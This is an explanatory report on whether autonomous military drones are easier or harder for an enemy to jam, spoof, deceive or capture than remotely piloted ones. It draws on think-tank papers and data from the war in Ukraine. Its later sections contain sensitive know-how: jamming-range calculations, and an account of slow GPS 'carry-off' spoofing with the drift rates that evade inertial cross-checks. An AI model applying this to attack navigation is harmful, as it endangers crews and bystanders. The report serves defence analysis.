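# Are Autonomous Military Vehicles Easier or Harder for an Enemy to Exploit?

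## What is being compared, and what counts as exploiting a vehicle?

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. Most of those in military service are remotely piloted, meaning a person elsewhere watches video from the vehicle and steers it over a communication link. Armed forces are now shifting parts of the pilot's work to onboard software, which finds the route, recognises objects or picks out targets without continuous human control. Vehicles that work this way are called autonomous, and analysts disagree about whether they are easier or harder for an enemy to jam, hijack or deceive than remotely piloted ones.

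Labour is one reason for the change. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. A single small strike drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the strike. The other reason is that an enemy can cut the link. Governments are reorganising in response. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command at the end of September 2026.

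### The vehicle and its links

The vehicle is one part of a larger system. Its flight computer (or drive computer, on a ground vehicle) reads sensors such as accelerometers and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to keep the vehicle steady. A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver works out position and time from the signals of GPS or a similar system. The control link carries the operator's commands to the vehicle and returns its video and status. The ground station, at the other end of the link, contains the operator's screens, radios and mission-planning software. *SoK* (Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, 2026), a review of 1,899 studies on the security of uncrewed vehicles, adds links to other vehicles, to fixed infrastructure such as mobile-phone networks, and to satellites. Some vehicles communicate through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect, and underwater vehicles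 mostly use sound because radio waves fade quickly in water.

The pilot of a remotely piloted vehicle makes the important judgements from a ground station. The vehicle sends camera pictures over a data link, and the pilot recognises a road or a tank in them and sends back a steering command. An autonomous vehicle makes these judgements on board. Recognition software, usually a neural network trained on many labelled images, turns the camera pictures into a list of objects and their positions. Planning software then chooses a route or an action, and the flight computer carries it out. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, explains that onboard processing reduces the data that has to cross the link, but a vehicle that communicates less must behave as expected with nobody monitoring it.

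### From remote control to full autonomy

Few vehicles are entirely human-controlled or entirely autonomous. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Department of Defense, illustrates the range with three ground vehicles in its summary *Countering Unmanned Vehicles* (Adelizzi and Koretsky, 2019). A soldier drives a bomb-disposal robot from a distance and controls everything it does. A robotic "wingman" acts on its own, but a person stays in contact and can override it. A self-driving truck operates without immediate human control. The British Ministry of Defence divides the same range into five levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous".

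*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classifies systems by what a person can still do once the machine is running. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval (human "in the loop"). In supervised operation, it continues unless a person stops it ("on the loop"). In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time ("out of the loop").

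These labels fit functions better than whole vehicles. In 2022 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology listed the MQ-9 Reaper as the only armed drone in British service capable of autonomous flight. It also wrote that, a few contested reports aside, uncrewed weapons did not make firing decisions without human authorisation. The Reaper was thus autonomous in navigation and remotely controlled in targeting. The US policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) likewise covers autonomous functions on crewed and remotely operated platforms. Weaknesses also differ by function. A drone that navigates by itself can hold its course when its communications link drops, but if it needs a person's approval to fire, it cannot strike until the link returns.

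Sources disagree about what "autonomous" means. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the US directive defines autonomy by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by the machine's sophistication, so a very simple device can count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that different groups use competing definitions and routinely conflate the categories. A CSIS brief, for example, states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a vehicle that runs a whole mission by itself, but its next sentence describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous. The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means something narrower. CSIS does describe navigation assistance and automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, so a claim about the weaknesses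 of "autonomous" vehicles usually concerns one or both of those.

### What an enemy can do

Exploitation means an enemy's deliberate use of a weakness to stop a vehicle, mislead it, take it over or learn from it. Shooting the vehicle down does not count. Neither does a software fault that nobody provoked, although an enemy may later find a way to provoke the same fault.

Several attacks work through signals. Jamming drowns out the signal a receiver needs with a stronger one. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine; a vehicle with a spoofed satellite navigation receiver may fly to the wrong place. In the literature they reviewed, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh found that attempts to deny a signal commonly target control links, while attacks on navigation mostly use deception. Takeover goes further, making the vehicle accept the attacker's commands in place of the operator's.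 In interception, the enemy picks up the vehicle's video or position reports without affecting its behaviour. Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, class this as a passive attack and jamming as an active one. Encryption can hide the content of a transmission, but an enemy can still detect the transmission and infer that something is out there.

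Other attacks work by manipulating what the vehicle perceives. A dummy tank can deceive a human pilot as well as a computer. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make an image-recognition model miss or misread an object, though a person may see only an odd sticker. Scharre adds "behavioral hacking", in which the enemy learns how a system predictably responds, then sets up situations where it works as designed but does the wrong thing. Data poisoning happens much earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model errs in a way the attacker wants.

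The remaining attacks need access to the hardware or its supply chain. Before a mission, maintenance crews load software, routes and no-go areas by cable, memory card or short-range wireless, and Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh warn that crews often treat these channels as trusted. An enemy who corrupts one of them can change where the vehicle goes without attacking its radio link. An enemy who captures a downed drone can recover encryption keys, radio settings, mission logs and a copy of its software. If the recovered material includes the recognition model, the enemy moves from black-box access, where they can only observe or guess how the model behaves, to white-box access, where they can examine its internals.

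Autonomous and remotely piloted vehicles are exposed to some different attacks. An enemy can jam or take over a control link only if the vehicle has one. Adversarial patches and poisoned data work only against vehicles that carry a trained model, including some remotely piloted vehicles that use one to help the pilot. Both kinds of vehicle are vulnerable to spoofed satellite navigation, tampering before a mission, and capture.

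### Ways in, odds and harm

People arguing about vulnerability conflate three quantities: the number of ways an enemy can attack a vehicle, the likelihood that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack causes.

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can feed something into it or take something out. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh write that it grows "as autonomy and connectivity increase", but these two can move in opposite directions, since one purpose of autonomy is to let a vehicle communicate less. Counting entry points also gives the same weight to one that anyone with a transmitter can use and one that would take a state intelligence service a year to reach.

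Scharre defines risk as both the probability and the consequences of a loss of control, but treats the two separately. He measures the consequences by "damage potential", the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This rises with the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and with the delay before anyone steps in. His probability includes malfunctions and accidents as well as attacks, so it covers more than exploitation. The US directive likewise aims to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) makes finer distinctions, rating each drone attack separately for its damage, its disruption of the mission, its stealth and how difficult it is to carry out.

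An invented example shows why the separation matters. An army owns two models of strike drone. The remotely piloted model has three points an enemy can attack, which are its control link, satellite navigation receiver and maintenance port. The autonomous model flies with the link switched off but has five such points, which are its navigation receiver, maintenance port, recognition software, the software's training data and a stored map. An enemy attacks each model on 100 sorties. Jamming brings down the remotely piloted drone 40 times, and the army loses one drone each time. Deception works against the autonomous drone only 10 times, but each time the drone hits a friendly truck, for a total loss equal to six drones. Multiplying the number of successful attacks by the loss from each gives a total of 40 drones for the remotely piloted model and the equivalent of 60 for the autonomous one.

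| Invented figures | Remotely piloted | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Ways in | 3 | 5 |
| Successful attacks per 100 sorties | 40 | 10 |
| Cost of each success, in drones | 1 | 6 |
| Expected loss per 100 sorties, in drones | 40 | 60 |

The autonomous drone gives an enemy more ways to attack it but is exploited a quarter as often, and its owner's expected loss is still higher. If both models were unarmed and used for photography, the owner of a deceived autonomous drone would lose at most the drone itself. The expected loss would fall to 10, making the autonomous drone a much better choice than the other model, even with the same software and the same enemy.

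### More vulnerable than what?

The main comparison is between an autonomous vehicle and a remotely piloted one doing the same job. Much of the literature uses a different baseline. Adelizzi and Koretsky state that uncrewed vehicles have more exploitable vulnerabilities than crewed ones, because computers do everything a person aboard would otherwise do. That may well be right, but a remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard either, so the finding is of little use in judging how moving from remote control to autonomy changes a vehicle's vulnerability.

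Another baseline is older automation, such as a missile that follows programmed waypoints. It obeys rules that engineers wrote by hand, so it has no training data to poison and no learned recognition for a patch to fool, though a false position signal can still send it off course. A vehicle with a neural network clearly has some weaknesses that such a missile lacks. A remotely piloted drone lacks them too, but it may have other weaknesses that the vehicle avoids. Scharre's baseline is a weapon with a human in the loop, which for him includes a homing missile that someone fires at a particular radar. This is closer to the remotely piloted drone but not identical, because the homing missile needs no control link after launch.

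### Three answers

CSIS takes the view that autonomy makes vehicles less vulnerable. In its brief, it identifies the "tether", the continuous link to a human operator, as the one critical weakness shared by today's uncrewed systems. If electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts that link, most of these systems fall or drift off course. CSIS's proposed remedy is a vehicle that can navigate, find its target and choose how to strike without help.

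Vignard and Scharre make well-known arguments for the opposite answer. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard argues that autonomous weapons inherit the software flaws of conventional ones and add vulnerabilities that are unique to them or especially acute in them. These include tampered training data and the difficulty of knowing whether a weapon out of contact has been compromised. Scharre focuses more on harm, arguing that a failing weapon can do far more damage without a person to halt it, and that a flaw in one unit is likely to exist in every identical unit. Vignard concedes in a footnote that jamming leads some people to favour autonomy, but places electronic warfare outside the paper's scope. Vignard's paper therefore counts the weaknesses that autonomy brings but not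 the one it may remove, while CSIS's argument about the tether does roughly the reverse.

Adelizzi and Koretsky hold that autonomy changes a vehicle's weaknesses. In their comparison, remotely controlled vehicles are vulnerable to jamming, spoofing and "sometimes, decoys", whereas autonomous vehicles are generally vulnerable to anything that targets their perception and cognition, meaning what they sense and how they interpret it. These weaknesses overlap, since an autonomous vehicle that relies on satellite navigation can also be spoofed. Adelizzi and Koretsky don't say which set of weaknesses is worse. Their paper is a two-page summary of several projects, written for people who want to defeat an enemy's vehicles, and it reports no test results. They do agree with CSIS on one point, as they expect an adversary who sends uncrewed vehicles against the United States itself to need a high degree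 of autonomy, in part because US forces could jam the communications of less autonomous vehicles.

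## How much protection does removing the radio control link give?

CSIS argued that vehicles would be safer without a radio link to an operator. Atherton, a reporter for the defence outlet C4ISRNET, had made a similar argument in 2018. Atherton wrote that American crews in Nevada could fly drones on the other side of the world only because no hostile aircraft met them there and nobody interfered with their signals. Against an enemy who did interfere, the same drones would have to work with minimal human control.

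Autonomy also helps a vehicle that keeps its link, because the link carries less data when a person supervises the vehicle instead of steering it. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called CODE for drones that cooperate under jamming. Its specifications capped the link back to a human commander at 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. That is too slow for live video, but enough for a low-resolution snapshot about every two seconds.

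How much protection removing the radio control link gives depends on how much of an enemy's success comes through that link. It also depends on whether a vehicle needs autonomy to operate without radio.

### What a control link exposes

The best-known interception of drone video came to light in Iraq in 2009. In *Why Hollywood Security Is Better Than The Pentagon's*, Singer (2009) recounts that US forces captured a Shiite militia member whose laptop held recorded video from American drones. Insurgents had intercepted it with SkyGrabber, a $26 program for downloading films and music. They could do this because the drones sent some of their video unencrypted to command posts and to patrols with portable monitors. Anyone who saw their own house in the video could guess that the Americans were watching it. The US military had known of the weakness since its operations in the Balkans, when people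 in Eastern Europe with a satellite dish could watch special forces on raids. It assumed that enemies in the Middle East would not work out how to do the same.

If the drones had interpreted their own pictures and transmitted none, the insurgents would have had nothing to record. Encryption would have protected the video just as well, and the Pentagon chose it, although Singer expected refitting thousands of aircraft to be slow and expensive. Encryption did not become universal, however. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian attack team in 2024 and 2025. The team's first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles and crashes into the target, still used unencrypted analogue radio.

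The insurgents in Iraq never took control of a drone. Sending false commands is harder than listening, because a military link can require cryptographic proof that each command comes from the right operator. An enemy without the key can block commands but cannot replace them, so a well-designed radio already protects against hijacking. More autonomy could make a false command more dangerous. Singer argued that a human pilot would ignore an order to treat every American F-14 as an enemy MiG-29, whereas a robotic one would follow it.

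Transmitting also gives away the operator's position. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems in Contested Environments*, a study for a NATO-accredited air power centre, Haider (2014) warned that a control station's persistent transmissions may reveal its location, and that an enemy may prefer to attack the crew instead of the aircraft. Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre now actively target Ukrainian drone operators, according to a Forces News summary of a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

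An autonomous drone lets its crew transmit less, but enemy cameras can still spot the people carrying it to the launch site. A Ukrainian pilot told the policy institute CEPA that his team walks 5 to 7 km to its position because Russian drones spot vehicles on the way. Transmitting also exposes jammers, which StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) calls easy targets, when active, for drones that home in on their signals.

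### How close a jammed drone can get

A jammer's effect depends on distance as well as power. Radio power spreads out as it travels, so in free space it falls with the square of the distance. If both transmitters use similar antennas and the same channel, the ratio of jamming (J) to wanted signal (S) at the drone is

J/S = (jammer power ÷ controller power) × (controller distance ÷ jammer distance)²

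Suppose an operator with a 1 W controller is 10 km from a tank, and the tank carries a 10 W jammer. The drone flies straight from one to the other, and its link tolerates a jammer up to 100 times stronger than its own signal. Halfway there, the two distances are equal and the jamming is only 10 times stronger, so the operator keeps control. At 1 km from the tank it is 810 times stronger. Contact breaks where the ratio reaches 100. If r is the drone's distance from the tank in kilometres, that happens when

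10 × ((10 − r) ÷ r)² = 100

which gives r ≈ 2.4 km. Onboard guidance must cover everything from there to the target.

The operator could shrink the blackout to about 300 m by transmitting at 100 W, but would become much easier to find. Sending less data has a similar effect without the extra power. If a radio uses the same power and bandwidth to send a hundredth of the data, each bit carries a hundred times the energy, and the link tolerates roughly a hundred times more jamming. Partial autonomy could therefore make the remaining link harder to jam, because a supervisor sends occasional orders instead of a pilot's constant stick movements.

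Real jammers often have a shorter range than the example suggests. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m. Their range is possibly this short because a jammer has to cover many channels when its user does not know which one the drone is on. If the 10 W in the example were spread evenly over 150 channels, the drone's channel would get only about 0.07 W, and contact would break about 250 m from the tank. Russia also uses long-range jammers with large generators, which disrupt much wider areas.

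Terrain can cut the link even without a jammer. Jajcay reports that drones lost their connection as they neared the ground, because hills and buildings blocked the signal from an operator up to 10 km away. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let inertia carry it the rest of the way. That may work over the last few metres. But a drone that loses contact 2.4 km out, flying at 100 km/h, needs almost a minute and a half to reach its target, long enough for a truck moving at 40 km/h to travel nearly a kilometre.

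Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation, uses a camera and a small computer instead of relying on inertia. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it on the screen and locks on. Software then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, with or without the link. The drone has to lock on before it enters the jammed area, so the lock-on distance must exceed the jammer's reach. CSIS puts that distance at about 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. This is more than enough against a jammer with a 250 m reach, but too short for the 2.4 km reach in the worked example.

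Manufacturers offer different ways to close the gap. The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 m under heavy jamming, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. CSIS describes the ZIR kit as operating autonomously from as far as 3 km. VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction when jamming begins, so the pilot can regain control after the drone crosses the jammed strip. Cruise mode is less useful if the jammer is at the target, because the drone will still be jammed when it arrives.

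In all these systems a person normally confirms the target first, so the drone needs a working link for most of its flight. In Ukraine, removing the radio link has mostly meant that drones no longer need it at the end of the flight.

### What a vehicle does when the link drops

Larger remotely piloted aircraft have had a simpler form of autonomy for years. Their operators program a lost-link behaviour, such as returning to base if the aircraft receives no radio signal for more than 30 seconds. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, listed automatic return among proven capabilities that the armed forces underused.

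These behaviours protect the vehicle if it loses contact by accident, but an enemy who jams the link can choose when to trigger them.

| Lost-link behaviour | Benefit to the owner | Benefit to an enemy who jams on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The vehicle usually survives | The mission ends, and the route home may reveal the launch site |
| Loiter | The link may recover | The vehicle stays in a predictable place and uses up fuel |
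| Land | The vehicle avoids an uncontrolled crash | Troops nearby may capture it |
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not stop the attack | Nobody can call the vehicle back if the situation changes |

A vehicle must also know where it is to return to base, so an enemy who combined jamming with false satellite-navigation signals might bring it down somewhere else. The cheapest drones cannot return at all. Jajcay's FPV drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, and they fell out of the sky when Ukraine's own jammers came on without warning.

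Lost-link behaviour can fail without an enemy's help. On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators at Patuxent River in Maryland. Its autopilot kept it straight and level, a Navy official said, but it did not return to base as instructed and flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after about half an hour, and investigators blamed a software problem. A programmed response to jamming therefore counts as protection only if somebody has tested it under the conditions in which it will have to run.

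### Hit rates and losses in Ukraine

Jajcay gives the fullest account of losses to jamming, using statistics he kept on his own team's sorties in the Donbas. Enemy electronic warfare brought down 31 percent of them. Ukrainian jamming that the team had not heard about in advance accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3. In about 10 percent, the drone reached its target but the warhead failed to explode. The team scored a successful hit on 43 percent of sorties. These figures come from one team in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front, and commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly active.

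Estimates for other drones come mainly from people with a stake in the result. CSIS collected its figures from Ukrainian operators, military organisations and drone companies. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* repeats a figure that a Russian counter-drone unit gave the newspaper Izvestia.

| Drones | Share that hit | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
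| One team's manually flown FPVs, 2024–25 | 43%, or 20–30% counting missions the team had to decline | Jajcay, from his own statistics |
| Most cheap FPVs, flown manually | 10–15% | Ukrainian operators, to CSIS |
| FPVs with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Ukrainian operators, to CSIS |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Interviewees from military organisations and companies, to CSIS |
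| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | The same interviewees |
| Ukrainian FPVs in the Artemovsk (Bakhmut) area | 10% | A Russian counter-drone unit, in EurAsian Times |

The Russian and Ukrainian figures for manual flying roughly agree, but the agreement is less reassuring because both sources look better if Ukrainian drones fail. One is a Russian jamming unit, and the other is a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules. Ukrainian soldiers, who have less reason to understate their own results, gave CSIS similar numbers. Even the Russian unit blamed distance and terrain as well as jamming for the failures.

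The increase from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is the most important figure in the case for autonomy. CSIS reports that several interviewees agreed on it, but it is an estimate, not a trial result. The paper summarises the gain as "three to four times", which fits only if manual pilots start at about 20 percent; from 10 percent, the gain would be at least sevenfold. Compared with the paper's figure for highly skilled pilots, the improvement is between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

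Guided drones were also rare when the interviews took place. In 2024, when Ukraine was building nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, which Breaking Defense (2025) put at 0.5 percent of purchases. The article also cited Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The first modules may well have gone to better units or more valuable targets. The software also works best against large objects such as tanks and artillery, whereas many of Jajcay's sorties were second strikes on something a mortar or another drone had already hit.

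The definition of a hit also varies. Jajcay counted a sortie as successful only if the drone struck its intended target and exploded. Users of guidance modules expect the drone to land within what CSIS calls a "reasonable radius" of the target, where it may disable a tank without destroying it. Results also vary with weather and darkness, since few FPVs have night vision and none fly well in rain, snow or fog.

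Reports from 2026 describe wider use but give few measurements. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) says that AI targeting spread to FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Axe argues that AI targeting largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay had described, and reports relentless strikes on Russian supply convoys from the spring of 2026. Those strikes are good evidence that the drones work under jamming, but they don't show how many drones fail.

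People who use or study the systems are more cautious about what the software can do alone. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA about a strike in which the target lock held despite a patchy link. He also warned that recognition often fails among trees and puddles, so operators have to check it. UNN's Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication", 2026) concludes that AI helps drones under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Small drones also have little room for computers, and DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) identifies this limit, not the software, as the reason full autonomy remains out of reach.

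### Losing the radio without adding autonomy

Terminal guidance can raise hit rates for reasons other than reduced vulnerability to an enemy. CSIS lists four reasons why manual attacks fail: pilot error, jamming, terrain that blocks the signal, and targets that move. Video delays of two to three seconds make moving targets even harder to hit. Terminal guidance helps with all four problems, but only jamming involves an enemy exploiting the control link.

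Enemy jamming, friendly jamming and interference together caused about 37 of every 100 sorties by Jajcay's team to fail. If those drones had done as well as the other 63, the hit rate would have risen from 43 percent to roughly 68 percent. That is close to the 70–80 percent claimed for guided drones, and it would require no onboard intelligence, only a control link that jamming and interference could not disrupt.

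The same calculation gives a very different result for an average pilot. If that pilot hits 15 percent of the time and suffers the same radio losses, an undisturbed link would raise the rate to only about 24 percent, so most of the rise to 70 or 80 percent would have to come from better steering. In that case, the large multiplier in CSIS's paper mainly reflects how hard FPVs are to fly. That is a strong military reason to buy guidance modules, especially as soldiers can learn to use them in less than a day, but it is weaker evidence that autonomy makes a drone harder to exploit.

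Fibre-optic drones escape radio jamming without any autonomy. A pilot flies the drone by hand throughout the flight, through a fibre that unwinds from a spool on board. No radio signal gives away the crew's position, although the fibre leads back towards them.

Both armies now use fibre-optic drones in large numbers. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that they make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Another article in StrategyPage's *Winning* series gives lower shares for each side as a whole, at 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) cites the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that Russia stepped up its use of a fibre-optic model in November 2026. Volkov's unit was already using AI targeting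 when he spoke to CEPA, but the CEPA article describes the simpler fibre-optic drones as dominating the battlefield.

These figures are shares of drones in use and don't measure how often the drones hit. Comparing fibre-optic drones with guided radio drones, with similar pilots attacking similar targets in similar weather, would isolate the effect of autonomy. If both hit equally often, the benefit would come from escaping radio interference. If the guided drones hit much more often, the software would be contributing something more.

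Fibre has drawbacks that autonomy avoids. The spool's weight limits range and payload, as dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains. Jajcay, who had not used fibre-optic drones in his unit, reports that the fibre can snag on obstacles and that the drone cannot safely circle or double back. Several operators he spoke to resisted using fibre-optic drones. In mid-2025 a drone with 10 km of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. A guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to RBC-Ukraine, which is far less than doubling the price of a drone whose materials cost about $500 per sortie.

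Better radios are another alternative. The X2, a drone that the American company Skydio sent to Ukraine, used fixed frequencies and struggled badly against Russian jamming. Its successor, the X10D, can resist jamming and also navigate without GPS. Another American company, Shield AI, told CSIS that its V-BAT aircraft first relied on stronger links and rapid changes of frequency. The V-BAT later passed a test in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers running at once. By then it also carried software for navigating without GPS, so it is unclear from the test how much the radio and the software each contributed.

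Satellite links can carry video past hills, but the vehicle then depends on the satellite service. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported in October that problems with Starlink, the satellite internet service, were endangering Ukraine's gains against jet-powered drones.

Autonomy has its clearest advantage at distances too long for fibre. The middle-strike drones Axe describes operate up to about 240 km from the front, and Ukraine's long-range drones go much further. They must cross a 60 km strip of Russian electronic warfare systems along the border. An industry representative told CSIS that some of them follow planned routes and compare what their sensors detect with stored satellite and terrain data. However, the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil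 refineries, flies only parts of its route by itself, and an operator mainly controls the final approach. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operator's link works.

Few of these aircraft reach well-defended targets. dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones* cites a RUSI study in which about 10 of every 100 to 150 launched arrive. Air defences shoot many down, and autonomy offers no special protection against a missile.

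A weapon with no control link can still be vulnerable to radio interference if it relies on satellite navigation. The same RUSI study includes an example, GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket that steers by satellite and inertial navigation. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, Ukrainian military data put its share of successful hits at nearly 70 percent in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often about 8 percent in 2025. Russian air defences also improved over those years, so interference does not explain the whole fall. But Militarnyi reports that electronic warfare plays a significant role against weapons of this type, because they still depend on an outside radio signal for their position.

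## What outside signals does an autonomous vehicle still depend on?

Like the GMLRS rocket, most autonomous vehicles still depend on outside signals. Even with the pilot's link switched off, a vehicle may still receive satellite signals for position and time, messages from other vehicles, data from phone networks or communication satellites, and occasional orders from a commander.

Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh sort a vehicle's communications into four contexts, according to what is at the other end. An enemy has different options in each.

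| Other end | What a vehicle without a pilot may still receive | What an enemy can attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | Recall orders, new targets | Block an order, forge one, or replay an old one |
| Other vehicles | Positions, shared tasks, relayed messages | Pose as a member, swallow messages, send false positions |
| Infrastructure, such as phone masts | Data, updates, remote computing | Imitate a mast, or jam one network to force a switch to another |
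| Satellites | Position and time; long-distance data | Spoof navigation signals; jam or hijack a data connection |

A strike drone on a preset route may need only the navigation signals in the last row. A group of drones that divides up targets in flight also needs the signals in the second row. Phone networks are less suited to aircraft than to phones, because a drone at altitude has a clear line of sight to many masts at once. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh write that this makes jamming the drone's transmissions particularly effective.

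### How false satellite signals move a vehicle

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures when signals arrive from at least four satellites and uses them to calculate its own position and the time. Radio waves travel about 300 m in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in arrival time causes an error of about 300 m in the measured distance to that satellite. The satellites are some 20,000 km away and their signals are extremely faint at the ground, so a much closer transmitter can easily overpower them. Most civil signals also carry no proof of who sent them.

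A crude false signal makes the computed position jump, which a receiver can detect and reject. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe a slower form called "carry-off". The false signals start out matched to the true ones, so nothing seems to change when the receiver begins to follow them. Their timing then drifts, and the computed position drifts with it. If the computed position drifts east of the route, the autopilot steers west to correct it, which takes the real vehicle off the route while keeping the computed position on it.

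To detect this, the vehicle can compare its satellite position with a source that the enemy cannot transmit to. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and adds them up to estimate speed and position. It needs no outside signal, but its errors add up too. In a simplified case with a constant acceleration error *a*, the position error after time *t* is

error = ½ × a × t²

With an error of 0.001 m/s², the inertial unit's position is off by 180 m after ten minutes. Suppose the vehicle then compares the two positions and accepts any disagreement up to 180 m. A false drift of 1 m/s will have moved the vehicle 600 m, so even if the inertial error cancels part of that, the gap is at least 420 m and the check detects it. A drift of 0.2 m/s will have moved the vehicle only 120 m, so the check misses it unless the inertial error adds enough to push the gap past 180 m.

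Checking earlier makes the slower drift easier to detect, because after 200 seconds it amounts to 40 m and the inertial error to only 20 m. But an enemy could make the false position accelerate at 0.001 m/s², which would match the inertial error throughout and still move the vehicle 180 m in ten minutes. How far an enemy can divert a vehicle undetected therefore depends on the accuracy of its inertial unit. A cheap unit with ten times the error would be off by 1,800 m after ten minutes, enough to hide the 1 m/s drift as well.

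Many navigation systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial unit during the journey. If a false satellite position drifts slowly, the system can treat the drift as inertial error and wrongly adjust the inertial unit, which should have exposed the false signal.

The signals themselves offer other clues. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so a vehicle with several antennas can flag signals as suspect if they all come from one direction. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh also list changes in signal strength that do not match the vehicle's movements, and unexpected clock adjustments. The clock also matters for communication, since radios that change frequency in step or take turns transmitting need a shared time.

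### From the RQ-170 to the Baltic

Iran's capture of an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, in early December 2011 is the most famous alleged case of spoofing and one of the least certain. Iran showed the drone on television largely intact. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the control link, which made the aircraft fall back on its autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. If his account is true, Iran captured the drone by exploiting the automatic fallback meant to protect it.

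Nobody disputes that Iran captured the RQ-170, and President Obama acknowledged the loss, but accounts of how it happened differ. US officials said that they had lost control of the drone and had no indication that hostile fire had brought it down. American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial unit and uses GPS only secondarily. The intact airframe is consistent with the Iranian engineer's account, but also with a fault followed by a soft landing.

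There is much stronger evidence that false satellite signals can misdirect a vehicle. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin tested this on a small uncrewed helicopter at White Sands, New Mexico. While the helicopter hovered using satellite navigation, the team sent false signals from more than half a kilometre away that made it seem to be climbing. Its autopilot took it down, and a safety pilot had to take over by hand to prevent a crash. This was a cooperative test on a civil receiver, so it is weak evidence of how often an enemy would succeed against a military one. Laboratory research on detecting false signals is similarly limited because, according to Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, it still relies heavily on two collections of recorded signals, TEXBAT and OAKBAT.

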